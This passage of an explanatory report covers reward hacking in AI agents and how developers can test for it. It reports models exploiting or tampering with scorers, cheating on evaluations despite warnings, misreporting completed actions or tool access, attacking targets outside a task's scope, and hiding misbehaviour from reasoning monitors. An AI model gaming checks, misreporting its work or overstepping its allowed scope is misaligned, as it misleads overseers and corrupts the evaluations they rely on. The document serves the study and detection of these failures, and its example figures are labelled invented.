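The starting rate of 6.5% is hard to reconcile with the main results. Thaman describes it as an average across all models and tasks, but the 13 standard rates average about 4.6%. The 13 success rates do average about 83%, as expected. Thaman doesn't explain the discrepancy in the starting rate, which is small compared with the effect of the four changes.

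### DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have the same architecture and initial training on text. V3 then learned mainly from examples of good responses, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's exploit rate was 13.9% (95% interval 10.0% to 18.5%), and V3's was 0.6% (0.1% to 2.6%).

V3's rates of 0.4% to 0.8% in the four task groups can't be simple shares of runs, because each group had about 60 separately scored steps and a single exploit would already be about 1.7%. The overall intervals fit about 275 observations per model, which would mean roughly two exploits by V3 and 38 by R1-Zero. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

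The comparison between V3 and R1-Zero is good evidence that the later stages of training affect how often a model exploits a scorer. R1-Zero's reward is public and has only two terms, accuracy and format, but separating their effects would require a second R1-Zero trained on accuracy alone. The comparison also leaves out the base model that V3 and R1-Zero share. V3's training examples may have taught it to avoid shortcuts that the base model would have taken, in which case reinforcement learning may have increased exploitation by less than the gap suggests. R1-Zero also reasons at length before it acts, which gives it more chances to find a shortcut.

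*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, calls the comparison suggestive evidence from one model family and recommends reporting the absolute rates alongside any ratio. The ratio alone could mislead here, because R1-Zero's rate is 23 times V3's on the standard tasks and less than six times V3's on the hard ones, even though the difference grows from 13.3 to 18.4 percentage points.

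Thaman finds the same pattern at other companies, where models that rely more on reinforcement learning for reasoning have higher exploit rates. For example, o3 has a higher rate than GPT-4o. But these models differ in many more ways than the two DeepSeek models do. According to Thaman, the two Claude 4.5 models were also trained partly with reinforcement learning, yet they had no recorded exploits on the standard tasks. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always lead to a high exploit rate, and the choice of rewards and the rest of the training probably matter a good deal.

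### A benchmark with much higher rates

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) found far more reward hacking in newer models. They asked seven coding agents to improve a prediction program's score on a public test set. The data contained a planted pattern that could raise this score but would not help on a hidden set. Language-model judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, at 20.8%. Kimi's rate is low partly because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments.

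In half the runs, the instructions were only to improve the public score, so an agent that used the pattern arguably did what it was told. The other half included an explicit warning against such shortcuts and so give clearer evidence of cheating. The rate was still 54.0% with the warning, compared with 60.2% without it. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8% when the warning was included, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51.1% to 59.4%.

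Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on Thaman's standard tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.1% in Prasad and colleagues' evaluation, but the two studies measured different behaviour, so the scores don't show that the newer model cheats more. Thaman looked for specific actions in the log, such as changing a grading file. Prasad and colleagues judged whether the submitted solution relied on a pattern in data that the agent was supposed to use. An agent could rely on such patterns often without taking any of the actions Thaman looked for.

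### How the treatment of cheating changes a score

Cheating also distorts measurements of what a model can do. This happened in June when METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows.

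| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose, for example, that a model tries a long task ten times. It solves the task honestly twice, fails honestly three times and cheats five times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the evaluators discard those attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, so this task lies within it only if cheating counts as success.

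Counting cheating as failure underestimates a model that could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding cheating attempts requires assuming that the remaining ones are representative, and it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is about level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR says the prompts and the exact wording of a task can influence how often a model cheats. METR did the work under a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI had to approve the post, though it says the review didn't change its conclusions.

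### What developers report about their own models

Developers publish some of their own results in system cards, which describe pre-release testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on several relevant tests. In one, which used the hardest problems from a cybersecurity benchmark, OpenAI planted a second copy of the answer in a part of the test system that the agent had no permission to attack. Sol made a substantial attempt to reach this copy in 55.4% of runs, and Astra in none. Honest success was very rare, at 1.3% for Astra, so the test measures how a model behaves when it is almost certain to fail without cheating.

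OpenAI states that it penalised cheating on other tasks in training but did not build training tasks to match this test. It also warns that a rate of zero here is limited evidence about other situations. A UK AI Security Institute test in the same card supports this warning. In simulated security challenges, Astra attacked targets outside the task's scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited it more explicitly.

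Other tests in the card concern honesty about tools. OpenAI gave the models tasks that normally require a search, but made the search tool unavailable. Sol's final answer failed to mention this in 77.8% of runs, compared with 1.6% for Astra. This difference is nearly fiftyfold, whereas OpenAI had earlier reported a tenfold one, so the figures apparently come from an updated version of the test. Omitting the problem is not quite the same as claiming to have searched, but a separate coding test covers false claims directly, including those about completed actions, tool access and checks. In that test, Sol made misleading reports four times as often as Astra. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and ran both tests without the standard instructions that discourage it, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use.

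To estimate behaviour in more ordinary work, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with simulated tools. A monitor found low-severity problems in 13.62% of Astra's runs and 19.46% of Sol's, and reward hacking and deception were among the categories that declined. It found serious problems in 34 runs by Astra and 73 by Sol. But the monitor judged the models by their written reasoning, and the same card reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely to reveal misbehaviour. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore be due to the monitor missing more of Astra's misbehaviour.

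The online summary *Reward Hacking* gives figures for Anthropic's models from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The figures come from tests whose tasks have no honest solution, so an honest agent has to report failure.

| Model | Coding | Coding, told not to hack | Computer use | Computer use, told not to hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 3.8% |
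| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% | 24.0% | 31.6% |

The instruction not to hack lowered Mythos Preview's hacking rate in both settings, but Opus 4.6 hacked more often in the computer-use tasks when given that instruction. None of these rates measures how often either model would cheat on a task it could complete honestly.

### Needless tool calls

Rates of needless tool use come mainly from academic benchmarks, and they depend heavily on what counts as needless. *ToolFailBench* (2026) includes control questions that don't need a tool. Most of the 19 models tested used a tool on at most 1.61% of these questions, but the Llama-3.1 models often used one.

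*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) instead defines the need for a tool by what each model can do without it. By this standard, models made the wrong choice on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic questions, either calling a tool they didn't need or failing to call one they did. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, needless calls alone came to 38.2%. The stricter definition probably explains much of the gap between the two benchmarks, but they also test different models on different questions.

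Larger models can overuse tools too. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, or about two per task. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) compares models' decisions about whether to call a tool with the tool's effect on their answers. Even GPT-5.5 did not reliably distinguish cases where a tool helped from cases where it made no difference or did harm.

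These benchmarks are more relevant to tool rewards than the tests for scorer exploits are. But a needless call by a released model is not evidence of tool-call hacking, because outsiders don't know whether the developer rewarded calls. The habit could equally come from worked examples or the prompt. *ToolFailBench* also counts cases in which a model calls a tool and ignores the evidence it returns, which is the closest any of these benchmarks comes to measuring decorative calls. The strongest models rarely ignored the evidence.

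Format terms are even harder to assess from outside. The closest category in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* is output that passes a shallow check of its structure but omits the content. Thaman lists it among the main exploits of GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An agent could learn this exploit from a format term, but it could also learn it from a reward based only on outcomes if the program checking them was not thorough.

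## How to test an agent for this failure

Developers can see the reward formula and training logs of their own agents, so they can test directly for all four failures: auxiliary reward on wrong answers, decorative tool calls, tool choice based on an irrelevant cue, and tampering with the scorer. No single test covers all four. The tests below follow the order of a training run, so those that need the fewest resources come first.

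The example throughout is a fictional search agent, and all its numbers are invented. The agent earns 1 for a correct answer, 0.2 for valid format and up to 0.4 for grounding, in proportion to the share of the answer's words that appear in the retrieved passages. It loses 0.02 for each search.

### Before training: what bad policies earn

A scripted policy is a short program that behaves in one fixed way. Running a few that behave badly through the real scoring code shows what scores they would get.

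| Script (invented example) | Reward |
|---|---|
| Well-formatted wrong answer, no search | 0.20 |
| One search, then a wrong answer copied from a passage | 0.58 |
| Ten identical searches, then the same copied answer | 0.40 |
| One search, then an empty answer | 0.18 or 0.58 |
| Four searches, then a right answer with half its words from the passages | 1.32 |

The empty answer's score depends on whether the code returns 0 or 1 for its grounding, which is zero words out of zero. Empty citations can cause the same bug.

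The right answer scores highest on any one question, but the developer also has to compare averages over many questions. Copying from a passage earns at least 0.58 on every question, however hard. Suppose an honest agent answers 44% of questions correctly and has an average total reward of 0.70. An agent that always copies earns more as soon as 12% of its copied answers happen to be right.

*StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) includes a check of this kind for agents that run a simulated online clothes shop. The reward weights business growth at 0.7, reliable shipping and refunds at 0.2, and attending every period of the simulation at 0.1.

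| Script | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0.000 |
| Attends every period but never acts | 0.100 |
| Ships every order and decides nothing else | 0.463 |
| Follows a checklist | 0.638 |
| Sets priorities with simple rules | 0.764 |
| Tries every known exploit | 0.039 |

The script that only attends gets a score exactly equal to the weight on attendance. Raghuvanshi and colleagues require the two scripts that use judgement to outscore the one that only ships orders, and the exploiter to score below every honest script. They evidently don't count the script that does nothing as honest, since it scores less than the exploiter. They found exploits by auditing 756 earlier runs and searching the code. They closed each one, wrote a test for it and added it to the exploiter, which tries it again in every later calibration.

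Scripts can also reveal a reward that gives small and large losses the same score. When Raghuvanshi and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model, it almost never made a profit, and the business term scored every loss as 0. The rollouts in each group scored alike, so GRPO had nothing to learn from. The developers then let the training reward go below zero so that larger losses scored lower. Running two scripts that lose different amounts of money would have exposed the problem before training.

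Developers can also scan the reward code. *CUA-Gym* (2026), which builds training tasks for agents that operate a computer, automatically rejects code that gives a reward just because a file exists, since an agent could earn that reward with an empty file. It also rejects code that sets a "verified" flag without checking anything.

Scripts cover only the exploits that somebody thought of, and they don't show whether training would find them. A reward that a determined attacker can exploit may still favour better answers among ordinary ones, as a small follow-up experiment in *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) suggests. The paper mostly measures how far a model can exploit a written scoring guide when told to ignore honesty. In the follow-up, an ordinary model wrote five answers to each of 18 tasks without seeing the guide, which was then used to select the best answer for each task. Of the selected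 answers, 27.8% failed an independent check, compared with 44.4% of answers chosen at random.

A developer could run the same test on a tool-using agent by sampling five rollouts per question from the untrained model and keeping the one with the highest reward. If the chosen rollouts are less accurate than random ones, the reward already favours the wrong behaviour. A good result is weaker evidence that the reward is sound, because training optimises for the reward much more strongly than choosing the best of five rollouts does. *ImpossibleRubrics* didn't measure training, and its test didn't involve composite rewards for tool use.

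### During training: log every term

For each rollout, Verma's behavioural audit records the question, exact match, F1, each reward term, the queries, the number of calls, the retrieved documents and the type of failure. The full transcript is also worth keeping. Verma's reward code received only the text of the rollout and had to extract the tool calls from it, so a parsing error could distort the reward and the log in the same way.

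The developer can then plot each term beside held-out accuracy, as Liu and colleagues do for format and correctness in *GDPO*. Verma believes the audit would have caught the problem in the run that collapsed at step 1302. Verma did not test this, but it is plausible because exact match had already fallen by step 1000.

Computing the full reward on the held-out questions also helps. Otherwise, a gap between reward and accuracy could mean only that the training questions were easier. The table shows this reward for two checkpoints of the fictional agent, each tested on the same 500 questions.

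| Average per rollout (invented example) | Step 400 | Step 800 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome (accuracy) | 0.44 | 0.38 | −0.06 |
| Format | 0.16 | 0.20 | +0.04 |
| Grounding | 0.18 | 0.30 | +0.12 |
| Search cost | −0.08 | −0.04 | +0.04 |
| Total reward | 0.70 | 0.84 | +0.14 |

The auxiliary terms rose by 0.20 and the outcome term fell by 0.06, for a total gain of 0.14. Grounding accounted for 0.12 of the 0.20. The agent also cut its searches from four to two, so it is probably doing less research and copying more.

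The next step is to split the auxiliary reward between right and wrong answers. Suppose failed rollouts averaged 0.20 in auxiliary reward at step 400 and 0.45 at step 800. Their contribution to the overall average is the failure rate times that figure:

$$0.56 \times 0.20 = 0.112, \qquad 0.62 \times 0.45 = 0.279$$

Failed rollouts account for 0.167 of the 0.20 gain, or about five-sixths. A correctness gate would have removed that part of the gain. The gate would have made much less difference if most of the gain had come from right answers.

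The same calculation on Raghuvanshi and colleagues' published results is more encouraging. Training raised their model's average score from 0.136 to 0.373. The reliability score rose from 0.401 to 0.669 and attendance from 0.521 to 0.741. At weights of 0.2 and 0.1, these increases contributed about 0.054 and 0.022 to the gain. The remaining 0.161, about two-thirds of the gain, must have come from the business term. The share of episodes that ended in profit rose from 3% to 72%.

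A growing gap between training and held-out results can come from overfitting rather than reward hacking. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) trained agents to gain administrator rights on Linux systems, using four versions of the reward. Held-out success eventually fell with every version, including the one that rewarded only the outcome, while training success stayed high. The paper attributes this to overfitting. A developer who had trained only with the composite reward might have attributed it to reward hacking.

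The outcome-only run makes it possible to separate the two. Adding a bonus related to the number of rounds lowered success at step 1,000 from 83% to 75%, and adding it to a reward with a cost term lowered success from 87% to 79%. With 100 held-out runs per checkpoint, each gap is only about 1.5 standard errors, and the combined gap is about 2. The transcripts support the result, because agents trained with the bonus often tried familiar exploits before they had seen any evidence for them.

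### During training: measure what drives the updates

The average size of a term doesn't show how strongly it influences training, because GRPO learns only from differences within a group. A developer can measure this influence as the term's share of the variance in the group's rewards:

$$\text{share}_k = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(R_k, R)}{\operatorname{Var}(R)}$$

where $R_k$ is the reward from term $k$, including its weight, and $R$ is the total. The shares add up to 1. A share is negative if the term tends to be low when the total is high.

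The formula follows from a theorem by Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, on the correlation between a reward term and the advantage:

$$\operatorname{Corr}(R_k, A) = \frac{\sigma_k^2 + X_k}{\sigma\,\sigma_k}$$

where $\sigma_k$ and $\sigma$ are the standard deviations of the term and the total, and $X_k$ is the sum of the term's covariances with the other terms. Multiplying this correlation by $\sigma_k/\sigma$ gives the share.

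Here are two groups from the fictional agent, with format and search cost left out because they are the same in every rollout.

| Group (invented example) | Outcome rewards | Grounding rewards | Outcome share | Grounding share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One right answer | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 | 111% | −11% |
| No right answers | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 | 0% | 100% |

GRPO divides each group's centred rewards by their standard deviation, so both groups carry the same weight in training. The developer should therefore average the two groups' shares, which puts grounding's share at 44%. Pooling the variances would put it at only 5% and hide the problem. Pooling is right for training without this division.

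When one reward term varies much more than another, training can raise the first while the second falls. Ichihara and colleagues trained small models to translate English into Japanese with one reward for accuracy and one for readability, and the readability scores varied more. With GRPO, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in English.

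A large auxiliary share means that much of the optimization pressure comes from the auxiliary rewards, but it doesn't show that the agent is doing anything harmful. A large share is normal early in training, when the agent fails most questions and is still learning the format. Estimates from single groups of four or eight rollouts are noisy, so the developer should average over many groups. None of the work discussed here has tested whether these shares predict reward hacking in tool-using agents.

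### How many questions the comparison needs

Verma at first chose checkpoints using about 36 questions per test set. The top checkpoint scored 66.7% on TriviaQA and 41.7% on NQ. On 500 questions per set, it scored 55.6% and 35.0%, and some neighbouring checkpoints swapped ranks. Part of the drop is expected, because the highest of many noisy scores is likely to be inflated by luck. To avoid this, developers can choose a checkpoint on one set of questions and report its accuracy on another.

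For an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about ±16 points with 36 questions and ±4.4 points with 500. If two checkpoints are tested on independent samples of 500 questions each, the margin on the difference between their scores is about ±6.2 points, because both scores have sampling error. Verma's conclusion that 500 questions are enough to see a 5-point difference is therefore too optimistic. With independent samples, an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point drop takes roughly 1,570 questions per checkpoint.

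Testing both checkpoints on the same questions helps the developer detect a fall in performance. The fictional agent's fall from 44% to 38% is about 1.9 standard errors if the developer treats the samples as independent. If a question-by-question comparison shows that 70 answers went from right to wrong and 40 from wrong to right, the net loss of 30 has a standard error of $\sqrt{70+40}$, or about 10.5, so the fall is about 2.9 standard errors.

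The question files, answer extraction, tool description and search index have to stay the same between checkpoints, because adding more questions doesn't remove errors in the measurement itself. Verma's two evaluations of the final agent disagreed even with 500 questions per set.

### After training: remove the tools and alter their results

To find decorative tool calls when the agent answers correctly, the developer has to test it with its tools working normally, with the tools removed, and with the content of the tool results altered. The three outcomes together are more informative than any one alone.

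| Do working tools raise accuracy? | Does altering the results lower it? | Likely explanation | Innocent alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | The calls are decorative | The questions are too easy to need a tool |
| No | Yes | The agent follows the results but gains nothing from them | The altered text is unusually misleading |
| Yes | Yes | The agent uses the results | None needed |
| Yes | No | The calls help, but not through their content | The agent noticed the damage and searched again |

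In the last case, the calls may help by giving the agent more turns to reason. Returning a neutral message such as "no results" for the same number of turns would test this.

The benefit of searching can be hard to measure because the agent can already answer many test questions without tools. If searching raises accuracy by 30 points on the fifth of questions that need it and does nothing for the rest, the overall gain is 6 points, which is barely detectable with 500 questions. The developer should first run the agent on the questions several times without tools, then separately analyse the ones it usually fails.

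Removing a tool also changes the prompt, which can confuse an agent that has always had a tool. Tests with altered content need good replacements as well as bad ones, as in the image-cropping experiments. The developer should let the agent write new reasoning after the change, then record the agent's next action.

In a later version of their work, Ma and colleagues also added a tool that was deliberately irrelevant to the task. DeepResearcher's score fell from 38.9 to 31.8 on one set of biomedical questions and from 42.1 to 37.6 on another. Their own agent lost 1.7 and 0.4 points. This tests whether an agent can ignore an irrelevant tool, but not whether it reads the results of a useful one.

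Researchers have published each part of this procedure, but the studies discussed here don't validate the full procedure on search agents. One way to validate it would be to train a small agent with an uncapped bonus per tool call, confirm that it makes unnecessary calls, and check whether the tests distinguish it from an agent trained without the bonus.

### After training: vary suspected cues

To test for shortcuts, the developer gives the agent each question with and without a suspected cue and compares how often it calls the tool. As controls, the developer repeats the comparison on the untrained model and on a model trained without cues, as Yang and colleagues did.

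Their definition of a shortcut also requires that using the tool make a correct answer no more likely than not using it. They assume this holds for mathematics questions, where a web search should seldom help, and don't measure it. With real prompts, it is less obvious whether the condition holds. For example, the phrase "latest figures" rightly makes an agent more likely to search. The developer can check by comparing accuracy on the same questions with the tool required and with it forbidden.

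The test finds only cues that somebody suspects. Any template, tag or header that appears in only one source of training questions is a reasonable place to start. A developer who retrains to confirm a shortcut should use several random seeds.

### After training: read the record

Counting duplicate calls is easy, but it catches only some waste. In one of Verma's sample records, the agent searches for "capital of burkina", then "burkina faso capital city", then "ouagadougou". The first two queries are for the same fact, and the third contains the answer, yet the rollout's redundancy score is only 0.21. Comparing the retrieved documents as well as the queries would catch more repeats. Not every repeat is waste, though, since an agent may retry after an error or check a doubtful result.

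Someone should also read a random sample of transcripts, including successful ones. Reading is the only test here that can find all four failures, but it misses rare ones. If a reader finds no failures in 50 transcripts, the true rate could still be almost 6%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 transcripts with no failures. Thaman found no stated rationale in 28% of exploits, so looking for one isn't enough.

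Detecting tampering requires a log of the files the agent read and changed, and a second scoring of its output on a machine the agent can't reach. Thaman used both and checked 50 flagged runs by hand. Three of the flags were borderline errors, in which the agent had listed a directory but not used the information in it.

A language model can judge far more tool calls than people can read, but its judgments need to be checked against people's, separately for necessary and needless calls. Suppose 100 of 1,000 calls are needless, and the model correctly flags 90 of them but also flags 90 of the 900 necessary ones. Half of its flags are wrong, even though it agrees with people on 90% of calls.

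Yang and colleagues report no such check and describe their judge as a practical choice rather than a definitive standard. The judge isn't given the tool's result or the final answer, so it can't detect whether the agent used what it found. People who check a judge should also know how often the agent succeeds without the tool. Otherwise, they may call a search needless because they know the answer themselves.

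### What each test misses

| Test | Failure it can detect | What it misses | Innocent cause of the same reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted policies | Auxiliary reward on wrong answers; known ways to fool the scorer | Exploits nobody scripted | Partial credit intended for beginners |
| Best of five samples | Auxiliary reward on wrong answers | Exploits the untrained agent never tries | Chance, if there are few questions |
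| Separate curves for each term | Auxiliary reward on wrong answers | Decorative calls on right answers | Overfitting, or a change in how answers are worded |
| Auxiliary reward on failed rollouts | Auxiliary reward on wrong answers | Bonuses collected on right answers | The agent is learning the format first |
| Variance shares | Pressure towards auxiliary reward or decorative calls | Whether the agent has responded to it | Most questions are still too hard, or already too easy |
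| Tools removed or altered | Decorative calls | Cues and tampering | Easy questions, or recovery by another route |
| Prompts with and without a cue | Tool choice by an irrelevant cue | Cues nobody suspected | The cue carries real information about the task |
| Duplicate counts | Some decorative calls | Reworded repeats and single useless calls | Retrying after an error |
| Judge of necessity | Decorative or cue-driven calls | Necessary calls whose results the agent ignored | The judge knows something the agent doesn't |
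| Transcript reading | All four, in part | Rare failures, and those that leave no trace in the text | Clumsy wording about a result the agent did use |
| File logs and second scoring | Tampering | Wrong answers worded to fool an intact grader | Harmless contact with a grading file |

### When a test becomes part of the reward

Adding a good test to the reward may improve the agent, but the test then becomes weaker evidence because the agent has been trained to pass it. Ma and colleagues added a test that uses altered evidence to their reward, and Yang and colleagues added the judge of necessity.

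Ma and colleagues replaced a result with the word "content", and their agent noticed the change. But training had rewarded the agent for lowering its confidence when unrelated text replaced useful passages, so this test can't show whether it learned to read its evidence carefully or only to recognise text that doesn't belong. Changing a single fact in an otherwise relevant passage and checking the final answer would come closer to distinguishing the two.

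Choosing checkpoints or reward designs by their test results has a similar but weaker effect, because it favours whichever agent happens to pass. Developers can limit both problems by reserving some cues, one kind of altered content and a second judge for tests of the final agent. If the agent passes the tests it trained on but fails the new ones, it has probably learned to pass the specific tests used in training.
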